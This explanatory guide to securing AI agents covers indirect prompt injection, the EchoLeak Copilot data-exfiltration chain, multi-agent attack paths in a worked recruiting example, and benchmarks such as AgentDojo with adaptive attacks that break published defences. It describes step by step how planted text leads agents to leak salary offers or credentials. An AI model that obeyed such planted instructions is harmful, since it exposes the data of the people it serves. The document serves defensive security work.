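# Securing AI agents that act and interact, and tracing what they produce

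## What AI agents are and why the text they read can steer them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. For example, an agent with access to a calendar can move a meeting, whereas a chatbot can only suggest a new time. Businesses use agents to write and run code, search company files, handle email and operate websites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and a range of actions to choose from. Larger systems contain several agents and software that coordinates them.

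Agents also read much that neither their operators nor their users wrote, such as incoming email, web pages, shared documents and messages from other agents. A sentence that an outsider plants in this material can change what an agent does next, and the agent then acts with the permissions of the person it works for. This is called prompt injection, which means using text to make a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Anyone securing an agent, or judging whether it is secure, needs to find out who can put text in front of it, measure how often planted text succeeds, limit what the agent may do, and keep records for later investigation.

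### One turn of the loop

Suppose an employee asks an agent to check whether a supplier's latest invoice matches the order. The scaffolding first assembles a text that begins with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, followed by the employee's request. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. After a few dozen tokens, the output forms a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the tool call is a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name.

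The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so ordinary software recognises the tool call, runs the search with the employee's credentials and appends the result, such as the full text of three emails, to the same stream of tokens. The model then processes the whole stream again and either proposes another call, perhaps to the order database, or writes its answer to the employee.

By this second pass, the stream holds text from the developer, the employee and whoever sent the emails. The emails are untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. If one of them contains a sentence phrased as a request, the agent's next tool call may carry out the sender's request instead of the employee's. The software that executes the call cannot detect this from the call alone, because the call is well formed and comes from an agent with valid credentials.

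Other components add to the stream or act on what comes out of it. A tool is any function the agent can call, from a web search to a payment. Memory is text that an agent stores in one session and reads in a later one. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how they connect to each other.

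### Why the model cannot reliably tell commands from data

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's entry into a line of SQL, the language of database commands, any SQL in the entry can become part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with placeholders where the visitor's entries belong, and the database determines which operation to perform from that command alone. It treats the entries as values to store or compare and never executes them, whatever they contain, so the defence works without anyone having to recognise a hostile entry.

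A language model has no counterpart to the placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions in a SQL query. This is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 warning to developers by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He wrote it because he kept meeting experienced web security specialists who thought the two problems were the same. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line are both just text that the model uses to predict the next token.

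Developers use labels to separate system instructions, user messages and tool results, and they train models to give some of these priority over others. But all the tokens still pass through the same attention mechanism, the operation by which each position in the text draws on the content of the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) says that models learn to follow instructions from position, formatting conventions and statistical patterns. A label is therefore one more clue the model uses in its predictions. The paper proposes wrapping every instruction and piece of data in typed, numbered blocks and training the model to carry out only those instructions that an explicit call names. This gives the model a much clearer clue, but it still relies on training to make the model follow it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*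 (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the point into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "send" gets the same embedding in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. Now take any procedure that looks only at the model's internal representations and has to guess whether a given piece came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest error it can reach is

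error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie inside the model. It is 0 when they produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error of 1 percent, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The formula is textbook statistics, so the result depends on whether the distributions overlap. They clearly do for raw embeddings, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. In the later layers, each token's representation also reflects the surrounding text, including any role label, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the distributions still overlap there. Their security property is also narrower than resistance to prompt injection in the usual sense. It requires that decisions such as tool authorisation stay the same when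 an untrusted text changes its encoding but keeps its meaning, so a model that followed every planted instruction, however encoded, would satisfy it. The preprint still gives a reason not to expect a guarantee from the model alone. It does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice, and it does not cover designs that enforce the separation between instructions and data by construction, such as systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides on tool calls.

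In computer security, "confused deputy" is an older term for a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the confusion arises from the way it works. He advises developers to assume that an attacker who reaches the model can do whatever its tools can do, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that contain no language model. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for language models.

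OWASP, a foundation that publishes standard lists of software risks, links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list for agentic applications, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly described people attacking a chatbot they were using. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text, usually to get around content rules or to make the model reveal its developer's instructions. The attacker is the user and usually can't affect other users.

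*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the case in which the attacker and the user are different people. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve while working for someone else, who becomes the victim. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with it. The attacker can leave the instructions on a web page or in a code repository until a search brings them up, or send them straight to the target, for instance by email. Greshake and colleagues showed the attack on Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), code-completion engines and applications they had built. Bing Chat's sidebar could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on the page influenced the model even when the user couldn't see them.

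They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and worked out what attacks this could allow once models had more tools. A planted instruction could copy itself into an assistant's memory and return in later sessions. An email assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass the instruction on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does. An attacker could influence whether and how an application called other programs. The evidence consisted of worked examples, which show that such attacks are possible but give little indication of how often they succeed.

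### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which carries the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711, shows the whole path from a stranger's text to a leak. Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their mailbox, their files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation could query it. Anyone, however, could send one of them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, sets out how his team at the security company Aim found the flaw and demonstrated it:

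1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions worded as if for a human reader. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions fails to flag it.
2. Some time later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot's search finds the email relevant and places its text in the stream beside internal material.
3. The model follows the planted instructions. It picks out sensitive information from the stream and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
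4. The employee's screen displays the answer and, in order to show the image, automatically requests that address.
5. The request, with the information inside it, reaches the attacker's server.

Two more safeguards came between the third step and the last, and both failed. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed one way of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee neither opens the email nor follows a link. The employee does have to ask something that brings up the email, so an attacker could write about common office topics such as onboarding or leave, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains.

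Copilot was the confused deputy here, because it had a right to the organisation's files and the sender did not. Ravia likens the email to a program with few privileges that gets a highly privileged program to fetch things for it. The leak also needed very few tools. Copilot could not send email by itself, but displaying a picture was enough to get the data out.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May by changing its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made the matter public on 11 June. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces a record in which the US cybersecurity agency lists exploitation as "none". In the same record, Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5, partly because only Microsoft counted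 the damage as reaching beyond the vulnerable component.

Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system. That claim is too strong, because researchers demonstrated the flaw and no attacker is known to have used it. Reddy and Gujral also worked from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack. Willison (2025), a software developer who has followed the subject since 2022, saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products that all combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or could extract only limited kinds of data.

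### When agents work with other agents

EchoLeak involved one model and one user. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated tasks. These systems are increasingly common, according to *Agent Security RFI*, a submission to NIST from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They carry an outsider's text further than a single agent would.

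A planted instruction can pass from one agent to another. Suppose a research agent summarises a web page for an orchestrator that has never seen the page. If the summary repeats an instruction planted there, the orchestrator receives it as part of another agent's report. Instructions can also pass through stored state. One agent may write a note into shared memory that another reads a week later, after the session in which the text first arrived has ended. Greshake and colleagues had already pointed to shared memory as a route by which an injection in one application could reach another.

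When an orchestrator delegates a task, it often passes on some of the user's permissions, and the agent that receives them may delegate again. The parties through which this authority passes form a delegation chain. A payment service at the end of the chain receives a valid credential but little information about who wanted the payment or what text prompted it.

Some harms may not require a compromised agent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation that works on risks from AI, told NIST that harmful behaviour can emerge from interactions between agents that each comply with their rules, and that monitoring agents one at a time cannot detect it. If so, a scheme that certifies each component separately would pass a dangerous system as secure. The argument is sound for monitors that look at each agent in isolation, but weaker for a monitor that records the messages between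 agents.

### What respondents told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its request for information on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. It asked about risks that come from the model inside the system and left aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms. The risks included attacks through hostile data (such as indirect prompt injection), models with planted backdoors, and models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens security. CAISI also asked which threats affect multi-agent systems but not single agents.

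*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, reports broad agreement among respondents that agents present novel security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that fundamental cybersecurity principles and practices remain relevant but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an independent digest of more than 80 substantive comments, reports that respondents ranked indirect prompt injection as the top threat. The *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes prompt injection as "a currently unsolved weakness". Anthropic also listed the poisoning of persistent memory and the tool supply chain as points of attack specific to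 agents.

These views come from organisations that chose to respond, many of which sell agents or agent security products, so their agreement is evidence of expert opinion and not of how often attacks occur. According to the Technology Policy Institute, most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a separate regime, and they treated its digital identity guidelines as a foundation that is incomplete for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft both objected that federal rules and guidance on security incidents do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, in which there may have been no break-in and every credential may have been valid.

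## Map who can influence each agent and what it can do

Securing a system of agents starts with finding out whose text can reach which actions. A team can work this out in five steps:

1. List the agents.
2. List everything each agent reads.
3. For every source on that list, write down who can add to it or change it.
4. List every action each agent can take.
5. Trace every path from an outside writer to a harmful action.

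For example, a recruiting system might have three agents. A recruiter types requests to an orchestrator, which has no direct access to company data and sends written instructions to the other two agents. The database agent searches the candidate database, reports what it finds and can change an applicant's status, for instance from "applied" to "shortlisted". The notification agent sends Slack messages to staff and email to any address. Applicants upload CVs and cover letters through a web form, which files them in the database automatically.

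Agents already do this kind of work in tests. In one run from *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long office tasks, an agent entered details from ten candidates' résumés into a database, then emailed rejections to those who had applied for posts with no openings.

### Drawing up the table

The first four steps produce a table like this one:

| Agent | What it reads | Who can write to that | What it can do |
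|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The recruiter's requests; reports from the other two agents | Recruiters; the other two agents | Instruct either agent; answer the recruiter |
| Database agent | The orchestrator's instructions; CVs and cover letters; interview notes and salary offers | The orchestrator; applicants; interviewers and HR staff | Read every record; change an applicant's status |
| Notification agent | The orchestrator's instructions | The orchestrator | Send Slack messages to staff; send email to any address |

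*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It counts participants as separate agents if other parts of the system can address them separately and their outputs can affect one another. Two agents running on the same model therefore need two rows, while a planning step and a checking step inside one agent share a row. If an agent can create sub-agents while it works, each type of sub-agent also needs a row.

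The column of writers is the easiest to get wrong. Strangers write much of what the candidate database holds, but a hurried reviewer might label it trusted because it is an internal system. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways an attacker could get text into a company database. A junior employee may have permission to add records, or a customer may send a complaint that the company's software files automatically.

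So far, the table links applicants only to the database agent. To find their indirect influence, the team first marks every agent that reads text from outsiders. It then marks every agent that reads messages from a marked agent, and repeats this step until it finds no more agents to mark. The database agent is marked in the first round, the orchestrator in the second and the notification agent in the third. An applicant can therefore influence all three agents, including the one that sends email. If a marked agent can write to a stored record, the team also marks every agent that later reads that record.

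The actions column should cover side effects as well as named tools. EchoLeak got data out through an image, and Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that makes a web request or gives the user a link to click can carry data to an attacker. A Slack message to staff could do this if it contained such a link. The team should also note which actions are irreversible. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, treats agents that contact candidates or change records as a separate class and calls for separate evidence on their permissions, irreversible effects, human approval and recovery.

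### From a cover letter to an outgoing email

With the table complete, the team can trace what a dishonest applicant might achieve:

1. The applicant adds a sentence to a cover letter asking for other candidates' salary offers and giving an email address.
2. A recruiter asks the orchestrator to compare the applicants for a post, and the orchestrator passes the question to the database agent.
3. The database agent reads the cover letter along with the others, follows the planted sentence and retrieves the salary offers. The recruiter has a right to see them, so the database allows the query.
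4. The database agent's report to the orchestrator includes the salary offers and a request to send them on.
5. The orchestrator treats this request as part of the task and instructs the notification agent.
6. The notification agent emails the salary offers to the applicant.

Naik and colleagues showed that this can happen in a personnel system they built with the same three roles. It had a private table of social security numbers, which the database agent could query only when a privileged user was asking. Because an attacker without that privilege could not get the numbers by talking to the system, the researchers planted text in a public table, and it took effect when a privileged user asked an ordinary question. Four of the five models they tested emailed the numbers to the attacker at least once, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it ran all three agents. All five are older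 models, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones would fail, but they show that access control on the database does not prevent this kind of leak. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies a defence called CaMeL to a similar layout, with a web agent and a Slack agent.

Naik and colleagues also mixed models, and their results suggest using the most robust model for the agents that work under the orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini, the most vulnerable model, in the other two roles, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries on average, depending on the test conditions. When they swapped the models, four of the six conditions produced no leaks, and the other two averaged one leak in 84 queries and one in 250. In the first setup, GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in its report, which hid the attacker's intent from the orchestrator.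 They tested only one pair of models this way, but the same thing could plausibly happen in any system where one agent summarises outside text for another.

Reviewing an agent's tools one at a time can miss attacks that combine them. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a failure that the security company Snyk reported in an agent connected to two MCP servers. One server fetched web pages, and the other converted files into a simple text format. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but hidden instructions on the page led the agent to read a local file through one server and send its contents out through the other. Each call was valid by itself, so the harm was visible only in the whole sequence.

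Agents with few permissions also belong on the map. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyzes a hypothetical company in which some agents can only draft text while others hold cloud credentials. The drafting agents can do little damage themselves, but they can pass a planted instruction to agents that can act on it. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that completes every step of this scenario.

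### A common vocabulary for attack paths

Yang and colleagues offer a standard way to describe such paths. In their framework, an attack begins from one of four positions, crosses one or more of six interfaces and ends in one or more of seven system-level risks.

An external attacker, such as the dishonest applicant, controls content or services outside the system. A user-level attacker, such as a dishonest recruiter, works through an authorised account. A member attacker controls one or more agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls a shared component such as the coordinator, the message router or the monitoring service. An attacker's position does not by itself determine what it can do, so Yang and colleagues want a threat model to state what the attacker can alter, how long the influence lasts and which property the defender is protecting.

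The interfaces are the points where influence crosses a boundary:

- Admission covers what the system lets in, including users, documents and new agents.
- Message transfer covers what agents tell one another.
- State propagation occurs when one agent stores text that affects another agent or a later run.
- Authority transfer and action covers delegation and the use of tools or credentials.
- Collective commitment occurs when several agents' outputs become one decision, such as a vote.
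- Detection and intervention covers monitoring, blocking and repair, which can act only on what the defender can observe.

The risks describe what has gone wrong by the end. Some examples below assume the company has added a panel of screening agents to score candidates.

| Risk | Meaning | Example in recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| Containment failure | Hostile influence escapes the agent or context it entered | Text in a cover letter shapes the orchestrator's instructions |
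| Loss of independence | Agents that should give separate evidence depend on one another or on a common source | Screening agents agree because they all read the same forged reference |
| Collective-decision integrity failure | An attacker changes a group decision | One compromised screening agent sways the panel's ranking |
| Trajectory and goal integrity failure | Interaction redirects a protected goal beyond its authorised limits | The panel drops the advertised criteria for ones the attacker prefers |
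| Cross-principal confidentiality breach | Protected information reaches a party with no right to it | Salary offers reach an applicant |
| Transitive authorisation failure | Instructions or delegated authority have effects outside their original purpose | A request to compare candidates leads to an email nobody asked for |
| Availability and resource-isolation failure | An attack on shared resources degrades service for other agents | A flood of messages stops interview invitations from going out |

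The cover letter passes through admission, message transfer, and authority transfer and action. This path ends in both a confidentiality breach and a transitive authorisation failure. In Yang and colleagues' running example, outside content takes almost the same path, through trusted agents to a privileged coding or email agent. If the database agent saved the planted sentence in a candidate's record and read it again a week later, the path would also include state propagation.

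The framework helps a team notice paths it has not considered, but it does not rank them by likelihood. The reviewed works show what researchers have studied, which may differ from what attackers do. Yang and colleagues found plenty of work on influence spreading between agents and on manipulated group decisions, but little evidence on redirected goals or attacks against shared resources. Having few published attacks of the latter two kinds does not mean a system is safe from them.

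### Testing whether a risk is truly multi-agent

An attack that succeeds in a multi-agent system might have succeeded against a single agent too. To find out, Yang and colleagues compare the outcome with and without the interaction between agents. If removing the interaction leaves the harm largely unchanged, the system has inherited a weakness of its individual agents. If the harm becomes rarer or less severe, the interaction was amplifying it. If it vanishes, it came from the combination of agents or steps.

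An investigator cannot study a harm that consists of a relation between agents by removing one of them. If two screening agents collude, removing one ends the collusion and leaves nothing to measure. The investigator has to keep the group and vary something about the relation, such as which agents can exchange messages.

For the salary leak, a fair test would give one agent both the database and the email tool, then run the same model with the same planted sentence and the same question from the recruiter. If this agent leaked as often as the three-agent system, dividing the work would have made no difference, and the company should focus on what any agent with those tools is allowed to do. If the three-agent system leaked more often, the company should examine the messages between agents, since paraphrasing may hide where a request came from. The three-agent system could also leak less often,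 as Yang and colleagues note that interaction does not always make a system less secure.

Comparisons between a lone agent and a multi-agent system are easy to confound. Naik and colleagues attacked a database agent alone and as part of larger systems. With GPT-4.1-mini and the largest database, a successful attack took an average of 42 queries against the lone agent and 13 against the system with an orchestrator and a notification agent. However, the lone agent could not send email, so the researchers had changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. The difference in queries therefore can't be attributed to the extra agents alone.

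When Claude Sonnet 4 ran every agent in the system, it never leaked data by email, but with only an orchestrator and a database agent, it sometimes copied the data into the public table. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that training against phishing had made the model wary of suspicious email addresses. If they are right, the difference is due to the goal rather than the number of agents.

### Two quick screens

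Tracing every path takes time, but checking for Willison's "lethal trifecta" is simpler and can show where to start. An agent has the trifecta when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, as Willison saw in EchoLeak. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid it entirely, because no filter reliably stops every attack.

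Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. A new session starts with a fresh context window (the text a model works from). The rule is broader than the trifecta because it also counts access to sensitive systems and changes of state.

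Both checks are easy to apply to the recruiting system:

| | Untrusted content | Private data | Sends data outside | Changes records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Only through reports | Only through reports | No | No |
| Database agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification agent | Only through instructions | Only through instructions | Yes | No |
| Whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

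If a reviewer counts only direct access, no single agent has the trifecta. The Rule of Two still flags the database agent, because changing an applicant's status is a change of state. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it would miss a cover letter that gets its author shortlisted without any data leaving the company.

If the company then makes the database agent read-only, every agent passes both checks, but the cover letter can still cause private data to be emailed out. One agent reads the untrusted text and the private data, and another sends the email. Willison describes a similar attack on Google's Antigravity, a programming tool. The security company PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web page could make the main agent collect credentials and code, then use a browser sub-agent to send them to a malicious site.

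The remedy is to count the properties across all the agents that exchange messages or share storage. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal reason to do this, which is that a collection of agents is itself a bigger agent. When agents share storage, the count also has to extend across sessions, because one agent could copy a salary offer into an ordinary-looking field on Monday and another could email that field on Friday from a fresh context window.

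Assessed as a whole, the recruiting system fails both checks, and Meta's ways of removing a property are hard to apply to it. The company cannot accept input only from trusted senders, because applications come from strangers. Removing access to private data would defeat much of the system's purpose. The remaining option is to restrict sending. Limiting email to addresses in the candidate database would not be enough, because the attacker is a candidate and has an address there. The company would also need to control the content, for instance by using fixed invitation templates or having a recruiter approve each message.

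Software outside the model could check combinations of actions instead. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that checking each action separately cannot stop an agent with permission to read confidential documents and send external email from leaking them. It proposes comparing every request with what has already happened in the session, including actions by other agents in the delegation chain, and refusing prohibited combinations. Those combinations are hard to define. A ban on reading candidate records and then sending email would stop the theft, but it would also stop ordinary interview invitations, so the company would have to distinguish reading contact details from reading salary offers.

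Neither screen covers a sentence planted by an applicant that only makes the database agent's summary of them more favorable. The recruiter reads the summary and makes the decision, so no tool is misused. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule does not address. In recruiting, this may be the most likely attack, because every applicant has a motive to try it.

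### The Five Eyes guidance and low-risk tasks

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when agents have more access than they need. In the guidance's example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.
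- Design and configuration risks include unvetted components, poor separation between agents and permission checks that run only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in an unintended way or follows a manipulated request. A software-update agent might delete firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to "clean up".
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one failure can spread.
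- Accountability risks arise when decisions pass through several agents with fragmented logs, so that investigators struggle to find out what caused an action.

The agencies want organisations to handle these risks within their existing cyber security programmes. They mainly advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, let designers or operators decide which actions require human approval, monitor agents continuously and extend their autonomy in stages. They also recommend using published threat lists, such as those from OWASP and the US research organisation MITRE, when modelling attacks.

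Threat lists can supplement a map but not replace it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats, and the highest scorer, OWASP's agentic security initiative, reached 65.3 percent coverage. The exact figure deserves little weight, because generative AI produced the initial list of threats and one certified professional did the first expert review.

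The most contentious recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, it rules out the recruiting system, which handles personal data and affects who gets a job. It also conflicts with current practice, as the guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Companies also want agents to do more. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a range of recruiting agents, including one that conducts interviews and another that it claims cuts recruiters' manual work per hire by 30 to 50 percent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assumes that agents are taking on increasingly complex roles across business systems.

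The restriction limits the damage even when every other defence fails, which matters while nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. But it also excludes much of the work for which companies buy agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that narrowing an agent's scope may make it less useful, and leaves deployers to weigh security against usefulness. The Five Eyes guidance itself recommends starting with low-risk tasks, increasing autonomy gradually and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. These measures would make little sense if agents were never to do anything sensitive. The restriction therefore works better as a starting point for new deployments than as a permanent limit.

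A company can also judge risk better by what an agent can reach than by what its task is called. In the recruiting system, the agent that summarises cover letters can also read every salary offer, and its reports can lead to an outgoing email, even though its task sounds harmless. A safer first version would give the agent only the applications for one post and let it draft invitations for a recruiter to check and send.

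## Measure how often planted instructions succeed

Testing shows how often an attack along one of the mapped paths works. For the recruiting system, a team could plant a request in one cover letter for other candidates' salary offers, ask the agents to compare applicants, and check whether they send an email containing the offers. The team should also check whether the recruiter got a correct comparison, because an agent that refused to open cover letters would leak nothing but couldn't do its job.

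The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate for the same agent can be 0 percent in one test and nearly 90 percent in another, depending on who writes the attacks and how many tries they get. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and who ran the test to interpret a published rate.

### How AgentDojo builds a test

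The best-known public test of this kind comes from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. They built four simulated workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds invented data that an agent can read and change through tools. A test case combines four things:

- A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill saved in a file.
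- An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account.
- A placeholder marks a spot where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the benchmark puts the attack text there. The designers recorded the tool calls that each user task requires, which lets them choose a spot the agent will actually read.
- Two checking programs inspect the outcome. One determines whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other whether it carried out the attacker's.

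The checkers are ordinary code. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which gave 629 cases. The current version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The benchmark also runs each injection task as if the user had requested it. If the agent fails even then, it lacks the skill for the task, so its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the attack. This check mattered in 2024, when more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task.

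AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met. An agent that stops working whenever a document looks suspicious would have a low attack success rate but also low utility under attack.

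AgentDojo's 2024 results are out of date. Models then completed fewer than 66 percent of the tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 percent of cases against the best agents. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it. However, the attacks supplied with AgentDojo no longer challenge strong models, and Anthropic reports that its Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection. AgentDojo's tasks and checkers are still valuable, and testers can add new attacks to them, as the designers intended.

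A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks that require the agent to change its plan partway through. As *StepGuard* (2026) describes it, AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't score well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

### Why fixed attacks mislead

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows whether it stops those attacks, but an attacker who is blocked will try something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds.

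Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The defences rely on extra wording in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate filter models, or checks that are supposedly hidden from the attacker.

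The attacks all repeat a loop in which the attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, and uses the most promising attempts to propose better ones. In the version used on AgentDojo, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score.

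The table shows some results for two models on 80 AgentDojo cases. "Fixed" is a standard attack text from the benchmark, and "adaptive" is the automated search. "Useful work" is the share of all AgentDojo user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Useful work (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed (GPT-5 Mini) | Adaptive (GPT-5 Mini) |
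|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (adds delimiters to the prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the data) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (reruns the model without the user's request) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

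The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a vendor who used that attack and model to test a product would have reported a perfect score even if the product did nothing. PIGuard reduced the success of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro the most, but it also cut useful work by almost half. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard did make the search less successful. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would also break that model at a high rate, though they did not test this.

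They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who wrote attacks by hand and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. At least one person succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent, and the search did better than the other two.

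Individual submissions rarely worked against the stronger models. With GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2 to 0.3 percent succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. At least one attacker still got through, so a developer could truthfully report a success rate well below 1 percent for a defence that had been broken.

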